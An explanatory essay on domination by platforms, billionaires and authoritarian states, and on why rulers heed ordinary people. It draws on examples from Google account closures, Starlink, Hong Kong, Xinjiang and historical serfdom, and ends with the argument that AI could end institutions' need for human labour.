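In 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his small son's groin was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, so he took some with his phone, which copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged them as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Kashmir Hill, who called him only Mark, reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that he lost his email, contacts and photographs of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company, and without that number he could not get the security codes for his other accounts.

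The police investigated and concluded that Mark had committed no crime. He asked the detective to tell Google, but the detective said there was nothing he could do. Google rejected Mark's appeal and stood by its decision even after Hill contacted the company. Mark thought about suing but decided it would cost too much. The state's power over him was far more frightening than Google's, since the state could have imprisoned him or taken his child. But the state had to investigate, and it cleared him, while Google was not required to do either.

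A low ranking can do as much damage as a closed account to someone who sells online. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon pushes sellers who offer lower prices on other sites so far down its search results that shoppers hardly ever find them. Amazon denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, these sellers can still leave Amazon, but they would lose most of their customers. They may not know why their sales fell, which makes the lower ranking very hard to appeal.

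Governments can also use private firms' power, by buying surveillance tools from them or ordering them to stop serving someone. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. A foreign government's decision had cost him access to ordinary services in his own country, and complaining to PayPal could not have helped because the company had to obey the sanctions.

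In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives people more ways to contest a platform's decisions. Platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must give reasons, and larger ones must offer a complaints procedure that is not wholly automated. Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, though its rulings do not bind the platform. These appeals cover services that publish what users upload, such as Instagram or YouTube, so they might not have got Mark his email back. American courts have usually dismissed lawsuits over closed accounts, ruling that companies may choose what to host or that users agreed to the terms.

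Competition helps people who plan ahead. Anyone can keep copies of their photographs and use a different company for their phone, so that losing a Google account would be only a nuisance. Few people do this, because having everything in one place is convenient and the chance of losing it is tiny. Platforms rarely interfere with most users, but their power over them still comes close to domination in Pettit's sense.

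### What can a billionaire do?

Gilens and Page's data could not show how much influence the very rich have, though their election spending is easier to count. A Brennan Center analysis described in Common Dreams' *'Oligarchy Is on the Ballot'* (2026) found that the 40 largest individual donors had put $2.4 billion into the US midterm elections by mid-October 2026. After adjusting for inflation, this was eight times what the top 40 had given by the same point in 2014. Common Dreams' *As Americans Head to the Polls, Here Are the Billionaires* (2026) reported on election day that Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, had spent nearly $446 million to help Republicans. That is a little under 4% of the $11.9 billion that the research group OpenSecrets expected all sides to spend.

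Most of the money goes to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Another $1.4 billion of midterm spending came from non-profits that do not reveal their donors. This weakens publicity as a limit, since voters cannot hold a candidate's backers against him without knowing who those backers are.

AI companies and their investors are also spending money on elections. Common Dreams' *172 Billionaire Families Have Spent Record $1.7 Billion on 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports $149 million in spending by the families of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. The *New York Times*, counting differently, put the two men's spending at $116 million. Some of this went to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is another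 of its large donors. Anthropic, a rival AI company, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into groups working on state elections. These companies want different things, which limits what any one of them can get, but all of them are trying to influence who will regulate them.

Heavy spending does not reliably win elections. In April 2025 Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million on the race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and his candidate lost by about ten points. Nearly half of his 2026 spending supported Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, who was behind in the polls on election day. Rich donors probably have more influence over questions that few voters follow, such as the details of a tax bill or an AI law, because politicians can please donors on those questions without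 losing many votes.

Owning something that other people cannot do without gives more direct power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022, leaving troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

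Musk may have had a good reason for refusing, but a private citizen was still deciding what a country could do in its own defence, and Ukrainians could not vote him out or take him to court. Electricity companies usually have a legal duty to supply their customers, but Starlink had no such duty in Crimea. Ukraine could not switch providers either, because nobody else offered a comparable service. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the service more secure but also left Ukraine more dependent on the American government.

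Other powerful people can limit what a billionaire does. After Musk fell out with Donald Trump in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts held by Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring the spacecraft NASA relied on to carry astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Each man could badly hurt the other, and neither acted on his threat. Ordinary Americans probably benefited from that restraint, but they had no part in the dispute.

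## Has it mattered to ordinary people who ruled them?

If one ruler whom people cannot control is much like another, as a sceptic might argue, most people's lives should change little when their country gains or loses democracy. Researchers have tested this by comparing incomes, deaths and happiness before and after such changes, and the results support more of the sceptic's view than one might expect.

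### Boring and tolerable

In *Everyday Authoritarianism is Boring and Tolerable* (2017), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky wrote that most Americans have a cartoonish idea of authoritarian rule. His example was Malaysia, where one coalition had governed for six decades without losing a general election, the government could detain people without trial, and business allies of the political elite owned most newspapers and broadcasters. Yet people went to work, ate lunch, worried about getting their children into good schools and complained freely to one another. Most critics would end up frustrated rather than murdered, and the quieter ones would never hear from the security forces.

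One reader replied under Pepinsky's essay that some Americans already lived in its cartoonish picture of authoritarian rule. He listed police searches, raids and shootings in poor neighbourhoods, and told those who found the country free that "you are not the one being stepped on". Pepinsky was writing about most people, so the reply does not refute him, but it does show how different life can be for the rest.

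In *Everyday Authoritarianism is Maddening and Stupid*, Pepinsky (2025) partly changed his mind. He still thought people would put up with authoritarian rule if society was orderly and the economy worked. But he had previously expected a democracy to end almost unnoticed, and he now thought Donald Trump's second administration was breaking the law in full view. He was also less optimistic that life would stay tolerable for most people. He wrote this less than a month after the inauguration, so it was mostly a forecast.

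Sixteen months after the first essay, Malaysian voters removed the coalition from power, and the courts later imprisoned a former prime minister, Najib Razak, over the theft of billions of dollars from a state investment fund. Daily life in Kuala Lumpur was probably much the same before and after the election. But Malaysians had kept a way to remove a corrupt leader, even though they would not have noticed its value day to day.

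Surveys seem to show that an authoritarian government can be very popular. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center interviewed more than 31,000 Chinese citizens between 2003 and 2016, and in 2016 about 95% said they were satisfied with the central government. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* points out that such figures may not reflect how well the government performs. People may also be afraid to tell a stranger that they dislike the Communist Party.

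A list experiment lets people admit something without anyone being able to tell who did. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% of people support Xi.

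Jason Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several of these experiments, most of which put support for the national government or its leaders between 62% and 77%. In Carter, Carter and Schick's experiment, which surveyed about 4,000 people online in 2020, around 94% said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was 65–70%. Only 8% of the people unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason when asked directly, while the lists implied that fear was holding back nearly 40% of all respondents.

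True support may be lower still, since some people might not answer any online survey honestly. But on these figures a majority of Chinese people support their government, and the sceptic can fairly say that most of them do not feel oppressed. The frightened 40% are harder for the sceptic to explain. The police have probably never touched most of them, but they have still given something up because of what the state could do to them, which is close to what Pettit means by domination.

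### Income and infant deaths

Democracies are much richer than dictatorships on average, but this does not show that democracy made them rich. Dictatorships also tend to collapse during recessions, which makes new democracies look worse than they are. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) tries to deal with both problems by estimating how income changed after 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The estimates allow for lasting differences between countries and for each country's income over the previous four years.

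"Democracy Does Cause Growth" estimates in its preferred model that democracy adds about 0.787% to income per person in the first year. Roughly 96.3% of each year's gain carries over to the next, so the total effect reaches 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21%, in the long run. Two other methods gave similar or slightly larger effects.

A country that is 20% richer after 25 years than it otherwise would have been has grown only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years. Few people would notice the difference from one payday to the next, though their children might be considerably better off.

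In *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (2022), the economist Markus Eberhardt let democracy's effect on incomes differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10%. He also showed that the result from one of the original methods stopped being statistically significant when he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development* (2019), he had shown that leaving out just Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan was enough to make it insignificant. He agrees that democracy raises incomes on average, but some countries may have gained a lot and others nothing.

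The evidence on health is easier to connect to particular families. Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys from 28 African countries that asked women about all the children they had ever had. He compared babies of the same mother before and after democratization, so his result cannot be due to changes in which women had children. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12% of the average, which means about 88 deaths per 1,000 births instead of about 100. About 900 of every 1,000 babies would have lived in either case, so for most mothers democracy made no difference to whether their babies survived.

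The longer extract in DemocracySpot's *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* reports that, with a couple of exceptions, infant mortality did not fall in this way where a dictator held elections and won them, or where one leader replaced another undemocratically. It fell when voters could replace the ruler. So the sceptic may be right that swapping one unaccountable ruler for another changes little, but still be wrong to think the same of losing a ruler who has to answer to voters.

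Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated that child mortality was about 19% lower 25 years after democratization, and their other methods gave larger falls. Using data from 170 countries, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) found in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* that adult life expectancy was about 3% higher ten years after a transition to democracy. According to *Democracy Matters for Child Health*, most studies find that democracy improves health, though a few find little or no effect. Reeves and Sochas (2022) argue in *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* that child mortality outcomes are better after transitions brought about by peaceful protest than after violent ones.

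### East Germany

East Germany went from dictatorship to democracy in less than a year. In a large annual survey, East Germans' average reported life satisfaction rose by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 between 1991 and 2001.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to money, and two papers by the same team seem to give different answers. *The value of reunification in Germany* (Frijters, Shields and Haisken-DeNew, 2004) puts the contribution of higher household incomes at about 12% and attributes most of the rise to better general circumstances, such as greater political freedom. But figures from the team's other paper, reported in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Frijters et al. (2004a)*, imply that income explains about half. Of a total rise of 0.545 points, higher incomes account for 0.281 among men and 0.255 among women.

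Even the lower estimate for income does not show that freedom explains the rest of the rise. "Better general circumstances" could also include working telephones, cleaner air and fuller shops. East Germans already had most of their political freedom by 1991, so freedom is an odd explanation for a rise that continued for another ten years.

Average life satisfaction in East Germany dropped sharply between 1990 and 1991, as factories closed and unemployment spread, and much of the later rise was a recovery from that drop. *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany* concludes that satisfaction in both parts of the country followed economic conditions more systematically than anything else. Losing a job seems to have mattered more to the average East German than the end of the secret police.

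Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2020), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, looked for damage that such averages could hide. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had many more informers in some counties than in others, partly because its regional offices worked differently. The researchers compared places on either side of the borders between these regions, where life was otherwise similar. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted institutions and one another less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. A 2016 version of the paper also found that they had less active social lives and that more of them moved away.

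Everyone in this comparison had lived under the same dictatorship, so it shows only the effect of more spying. The harm from dictatorship as a whole could be larger. The harm from spying also spread well beyond dissidents. A plumber who had never criticised the party could have been worse off because his neighbours had learned not to trust anyone.

### Hong Kong since 2020

Hong Kong was never a full democracy, but under British rule, and for more than twenty years after China took over in 1997, it had independent courts, outspoken newspapers and huge, lawful protests. In 2019 a bill allowing extradition to mainland China set off months of demonstrations, some violent. On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that punished vaguely defined crimes, such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces, with up to life in prison.

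People in politics and the press were the first to notice the change in how Hong Kong was ruled. In July 2020 more than 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary to choose pro-democracy candidates. Police later arrested its organisers and the candidates, and in 2024 a court sentenced 45 of them to between four and ten years in prison. *Apple Daily*, a popular newspaper that supported the protests, closed in 2021 after the authorities froze its assets and arrested its executives. In December 2025 a court convicted its founder, Jimmy Lai, of colluding with foreign forces.

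The restrictions then affected more people. The main teachers' union, with about 95,000 members, disbanded in 2021 after state media attacked it, so teachers with no interest in politics also lost their representation. Schools began teaching national security to children as young as six. In 2022 five speech therapists went to prison over picture books in which sheep defended their village against wolves, and in 2024 a man received 14 months for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan.

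Many other people noticed very little. In 2025 the Fraser Institute still ranked Hong Kong's economy as the freest in the world. A trader could move money, hire staff and sue a supplier much as before, and might well have been glad that there was no more tear gas in the business district. By mid-2025 police had arrested a little over 330 people on national security grounds, or about one resident in 23,000. They had arrested over 10,000 in connection with the 2019 protests, still only about one in 750.

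Arrests understate the change, though, because people alter what they do to avoid being arrested. In 2021 Beijing reduced the number of directly elected legislators and had officials vet every candidate. Turnout at the next election was about 30%, down from 58% in 2016. More than 160,000 people have moved to Britain on a visa scheme for Hong Kongers, giving up homes and careers. It is also harder to find out what the people who stayed think. The city's best-known independent pollsters stopped publishing results on several sensitive subjects in 2023.

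### Xinjiang since 2017

Xinjiang, in the far west of China, has about 26 million people. About 45% are Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim and speak a Turkic language, and 42% are Han, China's majority group. In 2017, after a series of deadly attacks that it blamed on Uyghur separatists, the government began detaining Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in huge numbers. Researchers commonly estimate that the camps held a million people or more. China calls them vocational training centres and says everyone had graduated by the end of 2019, but the region's courts have also sent hundreds of thousands of people to prison. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the abuses may amount to crimes against humanity.

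Most of the detainees were not dissidents. A leaked list from Karakax county records why officials held several hundred people. The reasons include praying, wearing a veil, applying for a passport and having too many children. Adrian Zenz, a researcher who analysed hacked police files, estimated that more than 12% of adults in Konasheher county were in a camp or prison in 2018.

Daily life changed even for Uyghurs who were not detained. They had to pass through checkpoints and hand over their phones, and many had to house officials who ate with them and reported on how religious they seemed. Xinjiang's official birth rate fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019, as the authorities enforced birth limits with sterilisations and contraceptive devices.

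Han residents of the same towns also queued at scanners, but visitors often saw police wave them through checkpoints where Uyghurs had to stop. Some of them felt safer. But being Han did not protect anyone who obstructed the party. According to Chinese government documents leaked to the *New York Times* in 2019, a Han official named Wang Yongzhi released more than 7,000 detainees from the county he ran, and the party had him prosecuted.

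An ordinary opinion poll could have missed nearly all of this. In the survey by Carter, Carter and Schick, respondents from ethnic minorities, who had the most to fear, were more likely than Han respondents to tell the researchers that they supported Xi. In the list experiments, however, support was about 20 points lower among minorities.

### Average days and worst days

In most of these cases, who ruled made little difference to most people's daily lives. It made much more difference to the risk of the worst outcomes, such as a long prison sentence, forced sterilisation or the death of a child, which happened to a minority. Political repression mainly affected people who dissented or belonged to a group the government targeted.

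A national average can almost completely hide severe harm to a minority. Suppose that detaining a million people in China reduced their life satisfaction from 10 to 0. The average across the country's 1.4 billion people would fall by about 0.007 points, which no survey could detect. Prisoners also do not answer surveys. The sceptic's claim that little would change "for most people" can therefore be true of a country that is committing atrocities against a minority.

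People who keep quiet and belong to the majority cannot be sure of staying safe, because the ruler decides who is in the safe group. They may have little to worry about for now, as in Hong Kong, with one arrest for every 23,000 people. But applying for a passport was routine paperwork for a Uyghur in 2015, and by 2017 the authorities could send him to a camp for having done it.

Some of the evidence suggests that bad rule also harms people who do not oppose it, including babies who die of preventable diseases. Stasi spying seems to have left whole communities poorer and less trusting. In the worst cases, almost everyone suffers. Between 1959 and 1961, a famine caused largely by Mao's policies killed tens of millions of Chinese people, most of them peasants who had not opposed him. Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with a free press, because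 a government that must face voters and journalists cannot ignore mass hunger.

Other evidence suggests that it matters less who rules. Singapore has had the same ruling party since 1959, and its people are richer and live longer than those of most democracies. Democracies have also persecuted minorities. In 1942 the United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and the Supreme Court allowed it. But the government closed the camps within four years and later compensated the survivors.

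The Communist Party had governed Xinjiang since 1949, so the region's ruler did not change between 2010 and 2018. A Uyghur in 2010 had no more control over the party than in 2018, so on the sceptic's argument he should already have had little to lose.

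## Why do governments and firms take account of ordinary people?

Even a ruler whom people cannot vote out needs them to grow food, pay taxes and guard his palace. This gives them leverage, which can limit what he does without giving any of them control over him.

### What people can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' dependence on ordinary people may do more than elections to keep governments serving them. It notes that even collecting taxes and keeping order depend on most people complying without constant force. The paper warns that AI could end this dependence.

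One person can rarely gain anything by withholding work or obedience. If one worker in a factory of 1,000 stops work, the owner loses a thousandth of his output and soon replaces her, while she loses all her pay. If everyone stops, he loses all his output and cannot easily find 1,000 replacements. Each worker therefore has to guess what the others will do, and even one who wants a strike to succeed may prefer to let others take the risk. Unions try to solve this problem with ballots, pickets and strike pay. Employers try to make it worse by sacking organisers or paying some workers extra to carry on.

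In December 1955 the black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped using the city's segregated buses. They had made up about three-quarters of the passengers. They kept up the boycott for more than a year, partly because their churches organised a pool of about 300 cars to get people to work. In April 1956 the bus company was losing so much money that it tried to stop enforcing segregation, but the city got a court order to stop it. The boycott hurt the company much more than it hurt the city government, and it took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregation on the buses.

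Governments are more vulnerable when people withhold taxes. In 1989 and 1990 the British government introduced the poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult, and millions of people did not pay it. Courts can easily pursue one defaulter but not millions, and the government had abolished the tax by 1993.

### Rulers who needed people and bargained

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who governed most of western Europe gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so mainly to avoid revolution. Years of riots preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Act still left about 23 million people without a vote. After a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park, a second Act in 1867 made working-class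 men the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

An elite that feared revolution could have offered the poor money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor could not have trusted such a promise, because the elite could stop paying once the threat passed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a poor household has £100 a year. In a year when the poor are able to revolt, the elite can tax itself to raise this to at most £200. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but leave the household with £150 a year permanently.

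If the poor can revolt only one year in ten, the household can expect £200 now but an average of only £110 a year afterwards, because the payments will stop whenever the threat of revolt passes. It would therefore do better to revolt. If the elite gives the poor the vote, however, they can award themselves £200 every year, and revolution is no longer worthwhile. If the poor can revolt eight years in ten, they can expect payments in most years, for an average of up to £180 a year, so the elite can prevent a revolution through payments alone and stay in power.

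On this account, votes made temporary leverage more permanent. The account also implies, surprisingly, that better-organised workers may get less political power. Germany, for example, had the largest socialist party in Europe, and its rulers responded with a welfare state but did not let parliament choose the government until 1919.

If fear of revolution led to reform, a revolution abroad should have made reform more likely even in a calm country. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested this in western Europe between 1820 and 1938. They counted only revolutionary events in other countries, because riots at home might have had the same causes as reform. One extra event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of potential voters who had the vote by just under two percentage points at first, and by about 33 points in the long run. The long-run figure is so large because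 countries seldom took votes back, but it is also more of an extrapolation. In a separate test, an extra event roughly doubled the odds of a major reform that year, though such reforms happened in fewer than 4% of the years they studied. Denmark and the Netherlands, for example, reformed in 1848 and 1849 after revolutions in France and Germany.

Peaceful protest may have been a more persuasive part of the threat of revolution than violence. Aidt and Franck found that violence affected the British general election of 1831, but that MPs voting on the reform bill responded to orderly meetings, demonstrations and petitions. These also showed politicians how many people could act together. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry between politicians also helped extend the vote, especially to women, who seemed unlikely to start a revolution.

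When workers are scarce, they can also bargain without threatening anyone. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, leaving landlords short of workers. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, and the courts fined thousands of people for taking more. But landlords who risked losing their crops had good reason to pay strangers the higher wage without asking where they came from. Over the following century, labourers' real wages roughly doubled, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

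### Rulers who needed people and used force

Serfdom spread in eastern Europe, where landlords also became short of workers. The economist Evsey Domar offered an explanation in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He argued that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. If peasants can move and there is spare land, they will farm for themselves, so landowners who want to live off other people's work have to stop them from leaving. On this view, a shortage of workers gives landowners more reason to enslave them, because each worker is more valuable.

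*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows how Domar's argument could be consistent with the English case, which seems to contradict it. In the paper's model, a worker who refuses an employer's terms gets whatever she could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to her before she escapes. Suppose a serf could earn 10 in town and her lord can inflict 6 of harm. She will accept any terms worth at least 4 to her. If the town wage rises to 12, she will hold out for at least 6. She may get even more, because the lord profits less from her labor when he has to offer her better terms, and so spends less on guards. If he can then inflict only 5 of harm, he has to offer her 7.

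A shortage of workers can raise wages in towns, but it can also raise the price of a lord's grain, which makes forcing peasants to work more profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion decreases if the effect on wages is larger and increases if the effect on grain prices is larger. They suggest that western Europe had enough towns for the wage effect to outweigh the price effect, while eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns and was selling grain to the west. This fits the history, but they did not test it with data.

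Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied Estonia, where German-speaking lords ruled Estonian serfs. Plague killed more than half the population between 1710 and 1712, but it struck neighbouring manors very unevenly, for reasons that apparently had little to do with how their lords treated people. Raster used written agreements that recorded how many days each serf household had to work for its lord. Manors that lost more people demanded more work. On the more cautious of his two estimates, a manor with losses one standard deviation greater than another's demanded about 8% more than the average amount.

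Lords worked serfs harder because they badly needed their labor, and this effect was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives. Lords controlled access to the towns and returned one another's runaways, and the serfs' revolts failed. On some manors, serfs had to bring in the lord's harvest while their own crops waited.

Needing people's labor did not always lead those in power to keep individual workers alive. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on enslaved Africans, but they worked many of them to death because they could buy others. An employer who needs workers may still be able to replace any one of them.

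### Settlers who wanted the land

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers mostly wanted indigenous people's land rather than their work, so they had a reason to get rid of them. He contrasted this with slavery in the United States, where the child of an enslaved mother was legally a slave, which gave her owner another worker. Officials, however, often treated people with some non-Indian ancestry as no longer Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

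The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and good lawyers. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and the federal government did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died. Across the American South, planters brought enslaved people to grow cotton on land that Native nations had lost. The Cherokee had more legal protection than these enslaved people, but the government could do without the Cherokee, and their rights did not prevent their removal.

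Indigenous people did better where colonists needed them. Fur companies in Canada depended on indigenous hunters and trappers and for generations dealt with them as trading partners. Britain also wanted them as allies against the United States until the War of 1812 ended in 1814. Once the fur trade declined and settlers wanted land for farms, governments moved many indigenous people onto reserves.

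In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha responded to an uprising in 1904 by ordering his troops to kill the Herero or drive them out. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed exterminating them, partly because the colony needed their labour. Berlin cancelled the order after about two months, and the army then put survivors into forced-labour camps, where thousands more died. The demand for their labour may have kept some Herero alive, but it did not lead to decent treatment.

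Settlers' motives cannot explain every death. In much of the Americas, disease killed more indigenous people than soldiers did, and populations also collapsed where Spanish colonists badly wanted workers. But the Cherokee case shows that a right may do little to protect people when a government wants them gone and would lose nothing if they left.

### Do oil states neglect their people?

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work, so its rulers need much less from their citizens than other governments do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that such states therefore lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

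In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income and past type of government. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed with Ross in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back as far as 1800, they looked at whether countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. In general, they did not. Haber and Menaldo attributed Ross's result to the fact that many oil states had been undemocratic before anyone found the oil.

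Suppose a kingdom was a dictatorship in 1950, then found oil, and was still a dictatorship in 2000, while its neighbour had no oil and became a democracy in 1985. Comparing the two countries would link oil with dictatorship, but comparing the kingdom with its own past would show no change. The first comparison can mislead because the kingdom's history might have kept it a dictatorship even without oil. The second can mislead because oil might have prevented the kingdom from becoming a democracy as its neighbour did. Haber and Menaldo tried to address this second problem by also comparing oil states with the trend among other countries in their region, and still found no harm to democracy.

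Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so oil did not make rulers very independent. They found that oil did hinder democracy after governments took over their oil industries. This is probably the better reading, since the effect depends on who gets the money, but it rests on evidence from a few decades in which many of the oil states were in one region.

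Less democratic governments do not necessarily neglect their people. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents and do most of the work, but until reforms in 2020, most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and get free health care. Qatar treats its citizens far better than its migrant workers, even though it needs the migrants' labour more. The migrants are easy to deport and replace, while the royal family has to live among the citizens and would be in danger if they turned against it.

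Saudi Arabia's rulers evidently feared an uprising in 2011, when revolts spread through the Arab world and the king promised about $130 billion in new spending. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family has also collected a fortune from oil, but most people there have stayed poor. Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may or may not be generous, and the people have less power to make them share the wealth.

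### When soldiers and police refuse

A government that loses its workers' cooperation can try to force them to cooperate, but it needs other people to enforce this. Soldiers and police can overthrow a ruler themselves, and they can also decide whether the ruler stays in power by refusing to act.

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand reform. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, and a militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to defend socialism with weapons. Some militiamen had refused to take part, but nobody fired more because command broke down than because the forces mutinied. The city's acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and told his forces to hold back from a crowd much bigger than they had expected. The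 Soviet Union also kept its troops in their barracks.

Troops did fire in Beijing, four months before the Leipzig march. Residents had blocked the first columns of soldiers in May, and General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his men against the protesters. He later went to prison, and the party found other generals. On the night of 3–4 June, soldiers, many of them from distant provinces, shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

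One person who refuses to shoot, like one worker who goes on strike, is easy to replace. Rulers can also choose people who are less likely to refuse. Bahrain's monarchy recruits many of its police from abroad, and in 2011 it put down mass protests with the help of Saudi troops.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that a large, peaceful crowd is more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, and gives soldiers less reason to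 fear for their own lives.

Critics have questioned both the data and the direction of cause and effect. Soldiers may desert a government because it is already losing, so some defections are probably an effect of a campaign's success. Researchers are also more likely to overlook peaceful movements that the police crushed early, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. The figures still support the view that soldiers' loyalty matters, but they do not measure how likely soldiers are to refuse an order to fire.

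### Why need is not enough

British factory owners in the early nineteenth century needed many workers, but this did little to raise wages. Irwin and colleagues note that real wages stagnated between 1790 and 1830 while output per worker grew quickly, which they attribute to the workers' lack of bargaining power. Trade unions were illegal for most of this period. Robert Allen, the economic historian whose figures they use, gave more weight to new technology and the capital it required, so weak bargaining may be only part of the explanation. Wages rose much more in the second half of the century, when unions were stronger and millions emigrated.

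People have gained from their rulers' need for them when they could also go elsewhere or act together, and they have been in the strongest position when they could do both. Estonian lords needed their serfs more after the plague than before it, but the serfs ended up worse off because they could not leave or win a revolt. English labourers could go to other landlords, and the workers who wanted the vote in 1866 could fill Hyde Park. People who feel powerless may have this kind of protection without noticing it, since a government that expects a general strike will often back down before anyone calls one.

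## Would governments and firms still need people if AI did most of the work?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers could gradually stop needing ordinary people's work, taxes and obedience, without a coup or any AI system turning against its developers. Governments and firms would only have to keep choosing the better or cheaper worker, which would increasingly be a machine. The same ministries and companies could still exist at the end, so the argument is mainly about existing institutions using AI.

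### From replacing workers to ignoring them

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, though not always justly. They give two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy things. The institutions also rely on human work and thought at almost every step, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody is steering them. This reliance is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

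When a customer buys a cup of coffee, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help to supply it because they want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and workers' pay is about 60%. If AI did the customer's job, she would lose her wage and the coffee shop would no longer have a reason to serve her.

Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, and the workers they displaced moved to other tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which calculation to do. An AI system that can do both leaves people with fewer jobs to move into. Firms that kept people in charge out of caution would lose business to firms that did not. The law adds to the pressure to replace people, since employers usually have to pay workers a minimum wage and social security contributions but owe nothing similar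 for software.

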